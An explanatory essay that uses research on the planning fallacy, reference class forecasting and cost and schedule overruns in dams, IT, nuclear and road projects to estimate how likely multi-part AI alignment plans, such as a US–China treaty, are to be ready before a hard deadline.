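# How often ambitious reforms are delivered on schedule, and what that implies for AI alignment plans

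## The argument from past reforms to alignment plans

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) count a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and as misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. They distinguish alignment from control. A perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but developers might also keep control of a misaligned one with enough safety measures. An alignment plan is a proposal for aligning advanced AI and keeping it under control. Such plans often involve much more than engineering, because somebody has to require the safety measures, check that developers use them, and pay for them.

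Suppose a plan works only if three components are in place before AI reaches a level at which mistakes become very hard to undo. Researchers must find a safety technique that works on very capable systems. Governments must pass a law or sign a treaty that makes developers use it. There must also be an economic arrangement, such as funding for the research, compensation for those who lose money, or a limit on how much computing power any one company may use. How likely is it that all three will be in place in time?

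The question matters for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, likewise depends on a treaty that would halt dangerous advances until development can continue without catastrophic risk.

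One way to answer is to look at how other ambitious undertakings have gone. Governments and companies have been setting dates for tunnels, software systems, regulations and new institutions for a long time, and auditors and researchers have kept count of many of the results. The argument from that record to alignment plans has four premises:

1. The plan needs every one of its components by the deadline.
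2. Undertakings of each kind (technical, legal and economic) usually miss their dates.
3. Having all the components on time is less likely than having any one of them on time.
4. The past record carries over to AI.

If all four hold, the plan is unlikely to be ready in time, unless something sets it apart from the cases in the record.

The argument relies less on multiplying probabilities than it may seem to. If a plan cannot work without a treaty, and fewer than half of such treaties arrive on time, the plan will probably miss its deadline whatever happens to its other components. The third premise lowers the chance of on-time delivery further, but it is harder to say by how much.

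### Where each premise could fail

The first premise is false if the plan would still do most of its good with a part late or missing. Some proposals seem to fit this description. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) sets out three areas of work that it calls "independently useful": evaluations that measure how well AI systems comply with the law, technical methods for improving compliance, and institutional frameworks that help developers adopt those methods. Testing whether deployed systems obey the law is worth doing even if no regulator ever demands it, so a delay in the institutions would do some harm but leave the other work useful. An agreement to halt AI development is much harder to split up, because development would continue if the agreement left out a country able to carry on alone.

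A plan may also list more steps than it requires. One that spells out twelve steps can look less likely to succeed than one that lists three vague ones, even if the only difference is that its planner was more candid. Some of the twelve may be optional or have substitutes, and others may not be due at the start. For example, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI Futures Project's plan would begin with a crude stopgap deal and build from there to a mature regime.

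The word "deadline" in the first premise can mean a hard deadline or a soft one. A hard deadline is a date fixed by outside events, after which delivery is worth little. For example, the positions of the planets determine the launch window for a Mars probe. A soft deadline, such as the opening date of a new library, is one that people can move without much harm. The deadline for an alignment plan seems to be hard, because a safety technique is of little use if it arrives after people have lost control of an AI system.

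Nobody knows when this hard deadline will fall, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls the resulting problem for policymakers an "evidence dilemma": if they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society open to serious harm. Some plans also try to move the deadline. An agreement to slow AI development is meant to give a plan's other components more time, and if it is reached, their deadlines become less strict. But the agreement itself must still be in place before the original deadline, so the first premise fully applies to it.

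The second premise is a claim about base rates. A base rate is the share of comparable past cases that had a given outcome, and those cases make up the reference class. If 30 of 100 comparable reforms were delivered on time, the base rate of on-time delivery is 30%. The premise is false for any kind of component where a fair count shows that most undertakings finish by their first approved deadline.

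People tend to neglect base rates when they have a description of the particular case. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, describe Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail. Asked about his job, people judge how likely he is to be a librarian by how closely he resembles one, and overlook that farmers far outnumber librarians. In a related experiment, Tversky and Kahneman told one group of subjects that a set of personality sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. With no sketch to read, subjects correctly put the chance that a man was an engineer at 70% in the first group and 30% in the second. When they read a sketch that carried no information about the man's profession, both groups answered 50%.

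A detailed and well-argued plan may affect its readers in a similar way, because it resembles the sort of plan that works. This is an extrapolation, since the subjects were judging people, not projects. But Buehler et al. (1994) describe a closely related error in planners, who confidently expect their own project to finish on time while knowing that the vast majority of similar projects ran late. Evidence that really does distinguish a plan from its predecessors should still move the estimate away from the base rate, which is why the conclusion includes an "unless".

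The third premise can't be refuted outright, because the chance that several things all happen is never greater than the chance of the least likely one. But it loses most of its force if the components tend to arrive together. For instance, one political shock might bring both the treaty and the money. The chance of joint delivery, meaning all the required components in place by the same deadline, could then be close to the chance of the least likely component alone.

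People tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will occur. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets. One bet paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was 48% (0.9⁷), compared with 50% for the single draw. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the 90% and adjust downwards too little. They thought this error was especially important in planning, where a project succeeds only if each of a series of events occurs, and that it makes people too optimistic about finishing on time. Someone who correctly judges each step of a plan can therefore still be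 too confident that the whole plan will succeed.

The fourth premise fails if AI changes the rates, either because AI systems do much of the work or because the danger prompts an effort that ordinary reforms never get. The past rates could also be too optimistic for alignment plans, since a safety technique for systems that nobody has built yet may be harder to schedule than a tunnel.

### What counts as late

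The second premise depends on how people measure lateness, and they have more choice in this than the phrase "on time" suggests. Assessors measure delivery against a baseline, which is the approved date, budget and scope. Schedule overrun is the extra time a project took, as a percentage of the time planned in the baseline. Rebaselining means replacing the baseline during the project, so that assessors measure later progress against the new one. Partial implementation means delivering only part of a promised reform, or completing the formal step (such as passing a law or creating an office) without achieving its intended effect.

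An invented example shows how much depends on these definitions. A parliament approves a reform of private care homes, to be completed within 36 months. The reform includes a public register of homes, inspectors, and a fund to compensate residents when a home closes. By month 30 the work is well behind schedule, so the minister approves a new schedule of 60 months and drops the fund. At month 36 an office opens with a director and a register but no inspectors. The inspectors start work at month 60, but nobody ever sets up the fund.

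| What the assessor looks for | Date in the baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An office with a register | Month 36 (original) | On time |
| Register and inspectors | Month 60 (revised) | On time |
| Register and inspectors | Month 36 (original) | Two years late, an overrun of 67% |
| Register, inspectors and fund | Month 36 (original) | Never delivered |

All four verdicts are accurate. The last is hard to capture in statistics, because a project that never delivers its full scope has no overrun to record. A researcher who collects only completed projects will either leave it out or count the reduced version as complete, and both choices make the record look better than it was. Measuring against a revised schedule also makes delays look smaller. If the inspectors had started at month 66, they would have been six months late by the revised schedule and thirty months late by the original.

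US federal agencies often change their projects' baselines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed a random sample of 180 of the government's 778 major IT projects for its report *Information Technology* (2008). It estimated that agencies had rebaselined 48% of the 778, give or take 11 percentage points. Of the rebaselined projects, about half had been rebaselined at least twice and 11% four times or more. One aircraft navigation project, the Wide Area Augmentation System, had an original completion date of August 1999 and a revised one of December 2008. If it finished in December 2008, it would count as on time under the revised schedule, though more than nine years late under the original.

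There can be good reasons for a new baseline. If Congress changes what a system has to do, the old schedule no longer describes the job, and managers need a realistic one. The most common reason agencies gave for their latest rebaselining was a change in requirements, objectives or scope (55%), followed by a change in funding (44%). Only 4% cited overruns due to the project's own performance. That last figure probably deserves some suspicion, since the agencies were explaining their own record and GAO warned that rebaselining can "mask" overruns and delays. In earlier work on defence programmes, GAO had found that a new baseline reset measured cost growth to zero. Congress responded by requiring the Pentagon to report against the original baseline as well as the current one.

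A revised schedule doesn't help an alignment plan if the deadline is hard, because moving the treaty's target date doesn't delay the arrival of dangerous AI. Completing the formal step also counts for little. A treaty that is in force but has no inspectors is in the same position as the office at month 36. And if the plan needed the item that ministers cut from its scope, it fails even if everything else is delivered on time.

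A component can, however, be late against its baseline and still arrive early enough. If the care-home reform had been needed only by month 72, inspectors at month 60 would have been two years late but still a year before the deadline. The record of overruns therefore counts against a plan only to the extent that its schedule leaves little slack before the hard deadline. When there is slack, the argument is weaker, and the size of typical overruns matters more than how often they happen.

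### What a low chance of success leaves open

Even if the argument succeeds and a plan has only a 10% chance of being ready in time, it doesn't follow that the plan is worthless or that its rivals are better. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, makes roughly this point in Axios' *First look*, where he says "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even if the audience probably won't listen.

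A little arithmetic helps. Let p be the chance that everything is in place by the deadline, V the value of the plan if it is, and W the value of whatever exists if it isn't. The expected value of pursuing the plan is then

pV + (1 − p)W.

The argument from past reforms bears only on p, the probability that a plan is ready in time. Suppose the ambitious plan, with its 10% chance of being ready, would cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points if ready and by nothing otherwise. Its expected reduction is 2 points. A modest rival with an 80% chance of being ready, which would cut the risk by 1 point, has an expected reduction of 0.8 points. On these made-up numbers, the ambitious plan is worth 2.5 times as much as its rival, even though it is very unlikely to be ready. The rival's 80% deserves the same scrutiny, because that plan will also have components and deadlines.

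W is positive for a proposal whose parts are useful separately, and it may be negative for one that does harm if it stops half-way. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this worry about the *AI 2040* proposal. The deal would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while the world's computing power kept growing, roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, all that hardware would allow a much faster surge in AI capabilities than if there had been no deal. If W is minus 3 points in the example above, the ambitious plan scores minus 0.7, which is worse than the modest plan or doing nothing.

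## Forecasting a project from similar past projects

To estimate p, the chance that a plan is ready in time, a forecaster can work out how long each step should take and what might go wrong. This is called the inside view. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets most of those details aside and looks at how long similar projects took. Planners usually take the inside view, and their estimates are usually too optimistic.

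In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this error the planning fallacy and noted that people make it even after missing many earlier schedules. Wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same mistake when they are penalized for it. One cause is that people overestimate the chance of every step going well, as in the bet on drawing seven red marbles. Planners who add slack usually add too little to solve the problem.

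*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of making this mistake himself. He was on a team writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought his own team was, if anything, slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

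The expert already knew this when he wrote his first estimate, but he hadn't thought to use it. Even a forecast of "seven to ten years" would have been too optimistic, because it leaves out the 40% chance of never finishing.

### The planning fallacy in experiments

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses when they would hand them in. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and fewer than a third met their own prediction. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77).

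In another of their experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would get it done, 7% were about past experience, and only 3% were about problems that might come up. When asked about a time they had finished late, the students tended to blame something temporary or peculiar to that task. They were less likely to excuse their friends' lateness in this way.

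Buehler and his co-authors tested whether reminding people of their record would help them predict when they would finish a task. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A third group also recalled this, then described how the same thing could happen again.

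| Group | Average delay beyond prediction | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 1.3 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past work | 1.0 days | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Connected past work to this task | 0.1 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling past experience helped the students little unless they had to apply it to the current task. When they did, their predictions missed by as much as before but were as likely to be too late as too early. This still helps anyone judging a plan with several components, because errors in opposite directions can offset each other.

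People can also finish later than they predicted and still meet their deadline. In another study, 62 students had coursework with an external deadline. Only 39% finished by the time they had predicted, but 81% met the deadline. However, two governments that fall behind on negotiating a treaty can't catch up by working late the night before, as a student can with an essay.

These were small tasks, and most of them belonged to one person. *Backward planning* summarises later research that found the same tendency in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks. In large public projects, somebody may also have chosen early dates and low budgets to win approval.

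### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

Cost forecasts for large transport projects are usually too low, and they have not become more accurate over 70 years of records. Flyvbjerg argues that bad data and poor models can't explain this, because the errors they cause would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved. In his view, that leaves optimism bias, where planners honestly believe their forecasts, and strategic misrepresentation, where they knowingly understate costs and overstate benefits so that their project gets the money instead of a rival's.

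The Sydney Opera House seems to be an example of the second. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) reports that Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, announced a low budget and hurried construction before an election so that no successor could stop it. The building cost 102 million Australian dollars against an initial budget of 7 million, an overrun of about 1,400%. But the architect's son, Kim Utzon, says that the published budget was an eighth of the real one, so the real overrun was about 100%. If he is right, most of the 1,400% reflects the understated budget rather than how badly the work went.

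This affects which records are relevant to an alignment plan. A treaty date suggested by a researcher who gains nothing from making it early may need a smaller correction than a date given by a minister competing for funds. An AI company that promises a safety measure by a certain date, hoping to avoid regulation, has an incentive much like Cahill's.

Forecasts can also be biased when every planner is honest and their errors are random. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (Locatelli, 2018) describes the "winner's curse," in which a government that picks the proposal with the best ratio of benefits to costs tends to pick one whose planners were too optimistic. Readers who choose the most promising of several alignment plans face the same problem.

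Locatelli also reports the view of Peter Love, a professor at Curtin University, who thinks the evidence that psychology and politics explain past overruns is weak, and that researchers should look at how causes such as scope changes interact. The disagreement matters a lot for preventing delays but less for forecasting, because past overruns are a good guide whatever caused them, provided that the same causes are at work in the new project. But if Love is right, the forecast for a project that avoids the usual causes should be better than the average for its class.

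### From past overruns to a new date

Reference class forecasting is a way of taking the outside view systematically. The UK government adopted it for large transport projects in 2004. In Flyvbjerg's version, the forecaster

1. chooses a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison;
2. works out the distribution of overruns in that class; and
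3. uses the distribution to adjust the estimate for the new project.

The adjustment, called an uplift, is the percentage a planner must add to the original estimate to reach a chosen level of certainty. To find the uplift for 80% certainty, the forecaster sorts the past overruns from smallest to largest and takes the one that 80% of projects did not exceed.

*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) applies the method to Switzerland's planned underground store for nuclear waste. Researchers at Oxford Global Projects did the study for the Swiss Energy Foundation, which had already called for a bigger safety margin in the cost estimates. Their reference class for delays contains 200 nuclear projects, and they measured each project's delay against its schedule at the decision to build. The last column below applies their uplifts to an imaginary project in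 the same class with a 36-month plan.

| Certainty wanted | Schedule uplift | Finish date for a 36-month plan |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Month 43 |
| 50% | 40% | Month 50 |
| 80% | 104% | Month 73 |
| 90% | 145% | Month 88 |
| 95% | 163% | Month 95 |

A planner who can accept a 50% risk of being late should therefore promise delivery by month 50, and one who can accept only a 20% risk should promise month 73. When the deadline is fixed, it is more useful to work backwards from it and estimate the chance of meeting it. A project that had to be ready by month 60 could overrun by at most 67%. Between 60% and 65% of the class stayed within that limit, so the chance of being ready in time would be a little over 60%. The project could also finish well after month 95, since the longest delay in the class was 2,200%, which would turn three years into 69.

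This method assumes that the new project is as risky as the old ones. A forecaster who thinks it is safer can reduce the uplift, but the Swiss study warns against doing so without hard evidence, because that could reintroduce the optimism the method removed. Optimism could also return through the planner's own 36-month estimate. The uplift multiplies that estimate, so a planner who expects the uplift can offset it by starting with a lower number.

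Kahneman and Tversky's original procedure gives more weight to the individual case. The forecaster finds the average m for the reference class, makes an intuitive estimate x for the case at hand, and judges how well such estimates have predicted outcomes in the past, on a scale ρ from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The corrected estimate is

m + ρ(x − m).

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If ρ, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 8,800 copies. If ρ is zero, the forecast is 4,000, however impressive the manuscript. Nobody has much of a track record in predicting when alignment plans will be ready. That is a reason to keep ρ low and forecast close to the average for similar projects, if a suitable class of projects exists.

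### Whether the method improves forecasts

Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. Much later, Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) ran a partial test in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, using records of 25 large road projects. They removed one project at a time, calculated uplifts from the others, and checked whether these would have covered the removed project's cost overrun. The uplift meant to be enough 50% of the time covered the overrun in 9 of 18 cases, and the one meant to be enough 80% of the time covered it in 14 of 18 (78%).

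This is a good result, but for an easy version of the task. The project left out always came from the same department and period as the rest, so the test shows that the uplifts were about the right size for these roads, but not that they would suit roads planned ten years later or a different sort of project. The test also covered only costs. The study calculated uplifts for delays (26% for 50% certainty and 75% for 80% certainty at the earliest stage of planning), but didn't test them in the same way.

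The evidence that forecasts improved once governments adopted the method is much weaker. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors say that British projects have had smaller overruns since then, and they quote a transport official who said in 2012 that costs "remain very much under control". The official added that the uplifts were now too high compared with what projects cost. But a bigger budget makes an overrun less likely even if forecasting hasn't improved. A proper test would compare the size of forecast errors before and after the change, including overestimates. The student experiment found no improvement on that measure.

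The case for the method therefore rests mostly on its logic, which is that a new project will probably overrun by about as much as similar past projects did. The difficulty is deciding which past projects are similar.

### The reference class problem

Every project belongs to many classes, and how often projects run late differs between them. A new road in Hong Kong belongs with the Hong Kong roads in the study, about 8 in 10 of which were late, and with the 863 road projects in an international database, about 6 in 10 of which were late. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* describes how the probability of an event can change depending on how we classify it. Hájek argues that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of the problem, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. It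 is usually treated as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability as the frequency of an outcome within a class. Forecasters who call their 30% a personal judgement therefore still have to decide which similarities should guide it.

The choice of past projects can greatly change the forecast. An underground store for nuclear waste is both a nuclear project and a deep excavation. In the Swiss study, the median cost overrun was 68% for new nuclear power stations and 0% for deep mines. Someone who wanted the store to look cheap could have compared it only with the mines and still claimed to be taking the outside view.

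Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has complained about arguments of this kind for many years. In an email exchange with the economist Robin Hanson in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) said that nothing in the past was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view of when it would arrive. His later post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* calls disputes over which past cases to use "reference class tennis". One commenter had grouped the idea of rapidly self-improving AI with prophecies of a new world, which have always failed. Hanson had grouped such AI with the arrival of farming and industry, and had concluded that the economy might start doubling every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life. Each class supports a different forecast, and the past cases alone don't establish which class is right.

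Yudkowsky accepts the outside view in the kinds of cases where it has worked well. A student who finished the last three assignments a day or two before the deadline will probably finish the next one then too, even if the student says they will start early. This works because the new case is about as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. When the new case is much less similar, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. The term "outside view" can obscure this difference, because people now also use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound strange. Any of these may be sensible, but experiments on coursework don't support them.

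Hanson replied in the comments that he had never meant to end the discussion. He saw the two views as ends of a continuum and thought people should compare the track records of the concepts they were using. That standard seems fair, but it also applies to the inside view. Someone who rejects every reference class for AI still has to forecast somehow, and detailed reasoning about unprecedented projects doesn't have a good record either.

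Data can sometimes settle which past projects to compare. The Swiss researchers had data on a few finished nuclear waste stores, whose cost overruns were similar to those of nuclear power stations and significantly larger than those of deep mines, so they left the mines out. Their evidence for combining the two nuclear groups is weaker than it looks, though. Only 23 of the 200 projects in the schedule class were waste stores, and a statistical test on so few cases could easily miss a real difference. The median delays are more reassuring, at 40% or 41% for power stations and both types of waste store.

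Some projects have no finished examples to compare them with. Flyvbjerg admits that reference classes are harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past. Locatelli says the method doesn't apply at all to nuclear plants with radically different designs.

### An example: a US–China treaty on AI

A treaty between the United States and China to limit AI development is hard to match to one category of past projects. It could count as arms control, since two military rivals would be giving up something each might want to use against the other, and each would want to check that the other complied. It also resembles a trade deal because it would restrict products that companies sell for profit. If both governments came to see AI as an immediate danger to themselves, the closest match might be emergency cooperation.

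Suppose that 20% of arms control treaties, 50% of trade deals and 70% of emergency agreements were ready by their target dates. These rates are invented, but real ones could easily be as far apart. The simplest response is to report the whole range, 20% to 70%, which is enough if every plausible class supports the same conclusion. If all three rates were below 50%, the argument's second premise (that such undertakings usually miss their dates) would hold for the treaty whichever class was right. With the rates above, the premise holds for arms control treaties but not for emergency agreements.

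A narrower class contains fewer projects, which makes its on-time rate less certain. If only ten past treaties closely resembled this one and two of them were on time, the rate would be 20%, but a 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 51%. Kahneman and Tversky noted the same trade-off in forecasting book sales, where a broad class gives more reliable statistics but includes books less like the one being forecast.

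Forecasters also need to compare projects at the same stage. The Hong Kong uplift for 80% certainty fell from 75% when officials first accepted a project to 26% when it was ready for construction. Judging a treaty that researchers have only proposed by treaties that reached formal talks would leave out every proposal that governments ignored, and so make the new one look more promising than it is.

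Another response is to weight each class by its similarity to the new case. If arms control gets a weight of 60% and the other two get 20% each, the estimate is 36%. If emergency cooperation gets the 60% instead, the estimate is 56%. But similarity has no agreed scale, so people can adjust the weights until they get the answer they wanted.

The weights are easier to defend if they stand for the chances of events. Suppose that the talks would go like arms control unless a serious AI accident frightened both governments into treating them as an emergency, and that the chance of such an accident is s. Leaving trade deals aside, the chance of a treaty in time is

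0.7s + 0.2(1 − s).

With s at 25%, this comes to about 33%. It passes 50% only if s is above 60%. Two people who disagree about the treaty can then argue about how likely such an accident is, whether it would come early enough to leave time for negotiations, and whether the governments would respond by cooperating.

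## How often large projects finish late or over budget

The best-known counts of overruns cover construction and IT. The largest is a database compiled by Bent Flyvbjerg's team, with more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries. Only 8.5% of the projects kept to both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% did both and also delivered the promised benefits. These figures come from *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, which Friedemann quotes at length in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*.

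The 8.5% excludes projects that finished on time but went even 5% over budget, so the share that finished on time is at least 8.5% and could be much higher. The 0.5% is so low partly because benefits also tend to fall short. The economics blog Conversable Economist summarises a paper by Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester on 2,062 public investments of eight types. In every type, average costs were higher and average benefits lower than forecast, and the types with the largest cost overruns tended to have the largest benefit shortfalls.

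Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the final business case, when the owner commits the money, and leaves out inflation. Both choices make the overruns look smaller. Some would be several times larger if he measured from an early business case and included inflation.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected a large set of IT projects for *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, but nobody outside the team can inspect the whole database. They asked 367 firms for data and 29 agreed. Some of the 29 were consultancies with records of their clients' projects, so the data covers 872 firms. Freedom of information requests added projects from 104 US government agencies. The sample leaves out cancelled projects because organisations rarely record their final performance, and the researchers point out that including them would make the record worse. They also suspect that firms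 willing to share data manage their projects better than most, which is plausible but hard to check.

### Differences between types of project

Overruns vary greatly by type of project, both in average size and in how often they are extreme. A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes are common enough to largely determine the average.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Extreme overruns |
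|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% of Games were at least 50% over |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% of plants were at least 50% over |
| Large dams | 96% | About 20% cost more than double the estimate |
| IT | 73% | 18% of projects were at least 50% over |
| Rail | 45% | Fat tail |
| Roads | 20% | No fat tail |
| Wind power | 13% | No fat tail |
| Solar power | 1% | No fat tail |

The rail and road averages come from the original 258 projects, and the dam figures come from a separate study. The rest are from the book, and its averages for IT and wind also appear in *The sobering reality of project cost overruns*.

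The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the baselines differ. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier, 2016) measures the cost of the Games against the budget in the host city's bid, about seven years before the opening. This baseline is much earlier than a final business case, which probably explains some of the gap between the Olympics and the other rows. But a later baseline can hide overruns. London won the 2012 Games with an estimate that it had to roughly double two years later. When the final cost came in slightly below the new figure, the organisers announced that they had finished under budget.

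The table's percentages are all for cost, which researchers report much more often than delay. Delay matters more for an alignment plan with a hard deadline, and cost overruns are an unreliable guide to it. Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* gives both measures from a study of 662 energy projects by Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University. Geothermal plants went only 21% over budget on average but took 59% longer than planned. Nuclear plants cost about twice their estimates and took 64% longer than planned. Solar projects finished close to schedule and 2% under budget. Hurley, who wrote about the study for the university, reports that the average project across all the technologies was almost two years late.

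Averages also don't show how many projects were late. Of 121 pressurised water reactors listed in a technical annex from Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, 95% overran their schedules. The median delay was 40% and the average 61%. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found that the typical public-sector IT project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than expected.

### Fat tails in IT

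The 18% of IT projects that went more than 50% over budget had an average overrun of 447%. They add about 80 percentage points (0.18 × 447) to the average overrun for all IT projects. That average is 73%, so the other 82% must have finished about 9% under budget on average.

A manager who added the mean overrun of 73% to every IT budget would set aside too much for most projects and far too little for those in the tail. A project estimated at $1 million would get $1.73 million, but most such projects would need roughly $1 million, and the average one in the tail would need $5.47 million. The mean is more useful to a government with thousands of projects, which can use money left over from some to cover overruns on others.

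Even a large organisation will struggle to estimate that mean, though. In the 2022 study, which had cost data for 4,677 projects, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average, but the median ratio was 1.0 and underruns were about as common as overruns. The worst case was a small job to customise workflow software, which had a budget of $1,500 and ended up costing $425,000. That one project raised the average overrun by about 6 percentage points. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average overrun of only 27% in an earlier sample of 1,471 projects. The rise from 27% to 80% doesn't necessarily mean that project management got worse, since a few extreme cases can change the average a lot.

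The tail in the larger sample fits a power law, in which the share of projects beyond a given overrun shrinks much more slowly than it would under a bell curve. Among the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share that cost more than x times the estimate is roughly

(x/2)^(−1.3).

By this formula, 41% of them cost more than four times the estimate and 16% more than eight times. A power law with this exponent has a finite mean but infinite variance, so a sample's average stabilizes very slowly as the sample grows. For the most extreme projects, the fitted exponent was lower still, which makes the mean infinite too. Real budgets run out, which limits overruns, but the worst overrun so far is still a poor guide to how bad the next one could be.

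The researchers attribute this to dependencies between the parts of an IT system. A fault in one part forces changes to others, which can cause further faults. They showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce substantial overruns. The simulation doesn't establish that this happened in the 4,677 projects, but the idea is relevant to alignment plans, whose components also depend on each other. For example, inspectors can't verify compliance with a safety standard until researchers have worked out what to measure.

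Schedules seem less prone than budgets to extreme overruns. About one in six of the 1,471 projects was an extreme case, with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. A delay of that size would still make a five-year project take more than eight years.

### Large dams

Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014), in *Should we build more large dams?*, report delays in more detail than most such studies. They collected planning and evaluation documents from the World Bank, the Tennessee Valley Authority and similar bodies for 245 dams, built in 65 countries between 1934 and 2007. They used cost estimates from the time of the decision to build and adjusted for inflation. They measured schedules from the date the main financiers and decision makers approved the project to the date the dam was in full commercial operation.

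| | Cost | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dams that overran | About 3 in 4 | About 8 in 10 |
| Median overrun | 27% | 27% |
| Average overrun | 96% | 44% |

The median cost overrun and the median delay are the same, but the average cost overrun is more than twice the average delay because the worst cost overruns were much larger than the worst delays. A dam scheduled to take six years would have had about a one in five chance of finishing on time and about an even chance of finishing within seven and a half years.

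Forecasts of cost and time were no better at the end of the period than at the beginning. Dams with longer planned schedules had larger cost overruns, by about 5 or 6 percentage points for each extra year, which Ansar and his co-authors attribute to the difficulty of foreseeing distant risks such as changes in prices and exchange rates. Democracies didn't take significantly longer than autocracies to build dams, but they had longer delays relative to their schedules because they had promised earlier dates. So frequent delays can reflect optimistic promises as well as slow work, and a plan with a cautious date needs a smaller correction.

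The sample includes every large dam for which the team could find reliable records, out of about 45,000 in the world, so it isn't random, and development banks probably keep better records than most owners. A separate study gives some support to the cost findings. Baurzhan, Jenkins and Olasehinde-Williams found that 70% of 57 hydropower dams sponsored by the World Bank Group went over budget, although some dams may be in both samples. The schedule figures also exclude the years of surveys and political negotiation before approval.

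### Disputes about the figures

Flyvbjerg uses the term "iron law of megaprojects" for the general pattern of big projects costing more, taking longer and achieving less than their planners promised. In *Project delivery performance*, Chapman (2024) thinks that repetition has made this view look better supported than it is. He objects that outsiders can't check results from unpublished databases, and says Flyvbjerg's team could solve this by listing the projects it used.

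For his own study, Chapman used public records of all 138 major road schemes that England's highways agency completed between 2001 and 2016, so he did not select only the successful ones. Like Flyvbjerg, he measured overruns from the final decision to invest. The median overrun was 2.4%, and 42% of the schemes were on or under budget. In the second half of the period, the typical scheme finished 6% under budget.

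However, English roads are a favourable case. Roads are also among the safest types of project in Flyvbjerg's data, and Chapman accepts that one well-run agency may not be typical. He measured costs and benefits but not delays. His results are good evidence against applying a single overrun rate to every kind of project, but they don't show that nuclear plants or IT systems do better than Flyvbjerg says.

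Some of the disagreement is about which average to use. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a survey of earlier research, cites James Odeck's study of Norwegian roads, which found an average overrun of 7.9%. Chapman points out that the median in that study was only about 2%. He prefers medians because a few extreme cases can't distort them. But in a fat-tailed class of projects, those few cases account for much of the money, so it would be a mistake for whoever has to pay to ignore them. The share of past projects that finished within the time available is a better guide than either average to whether something will be ready by a fixed date.

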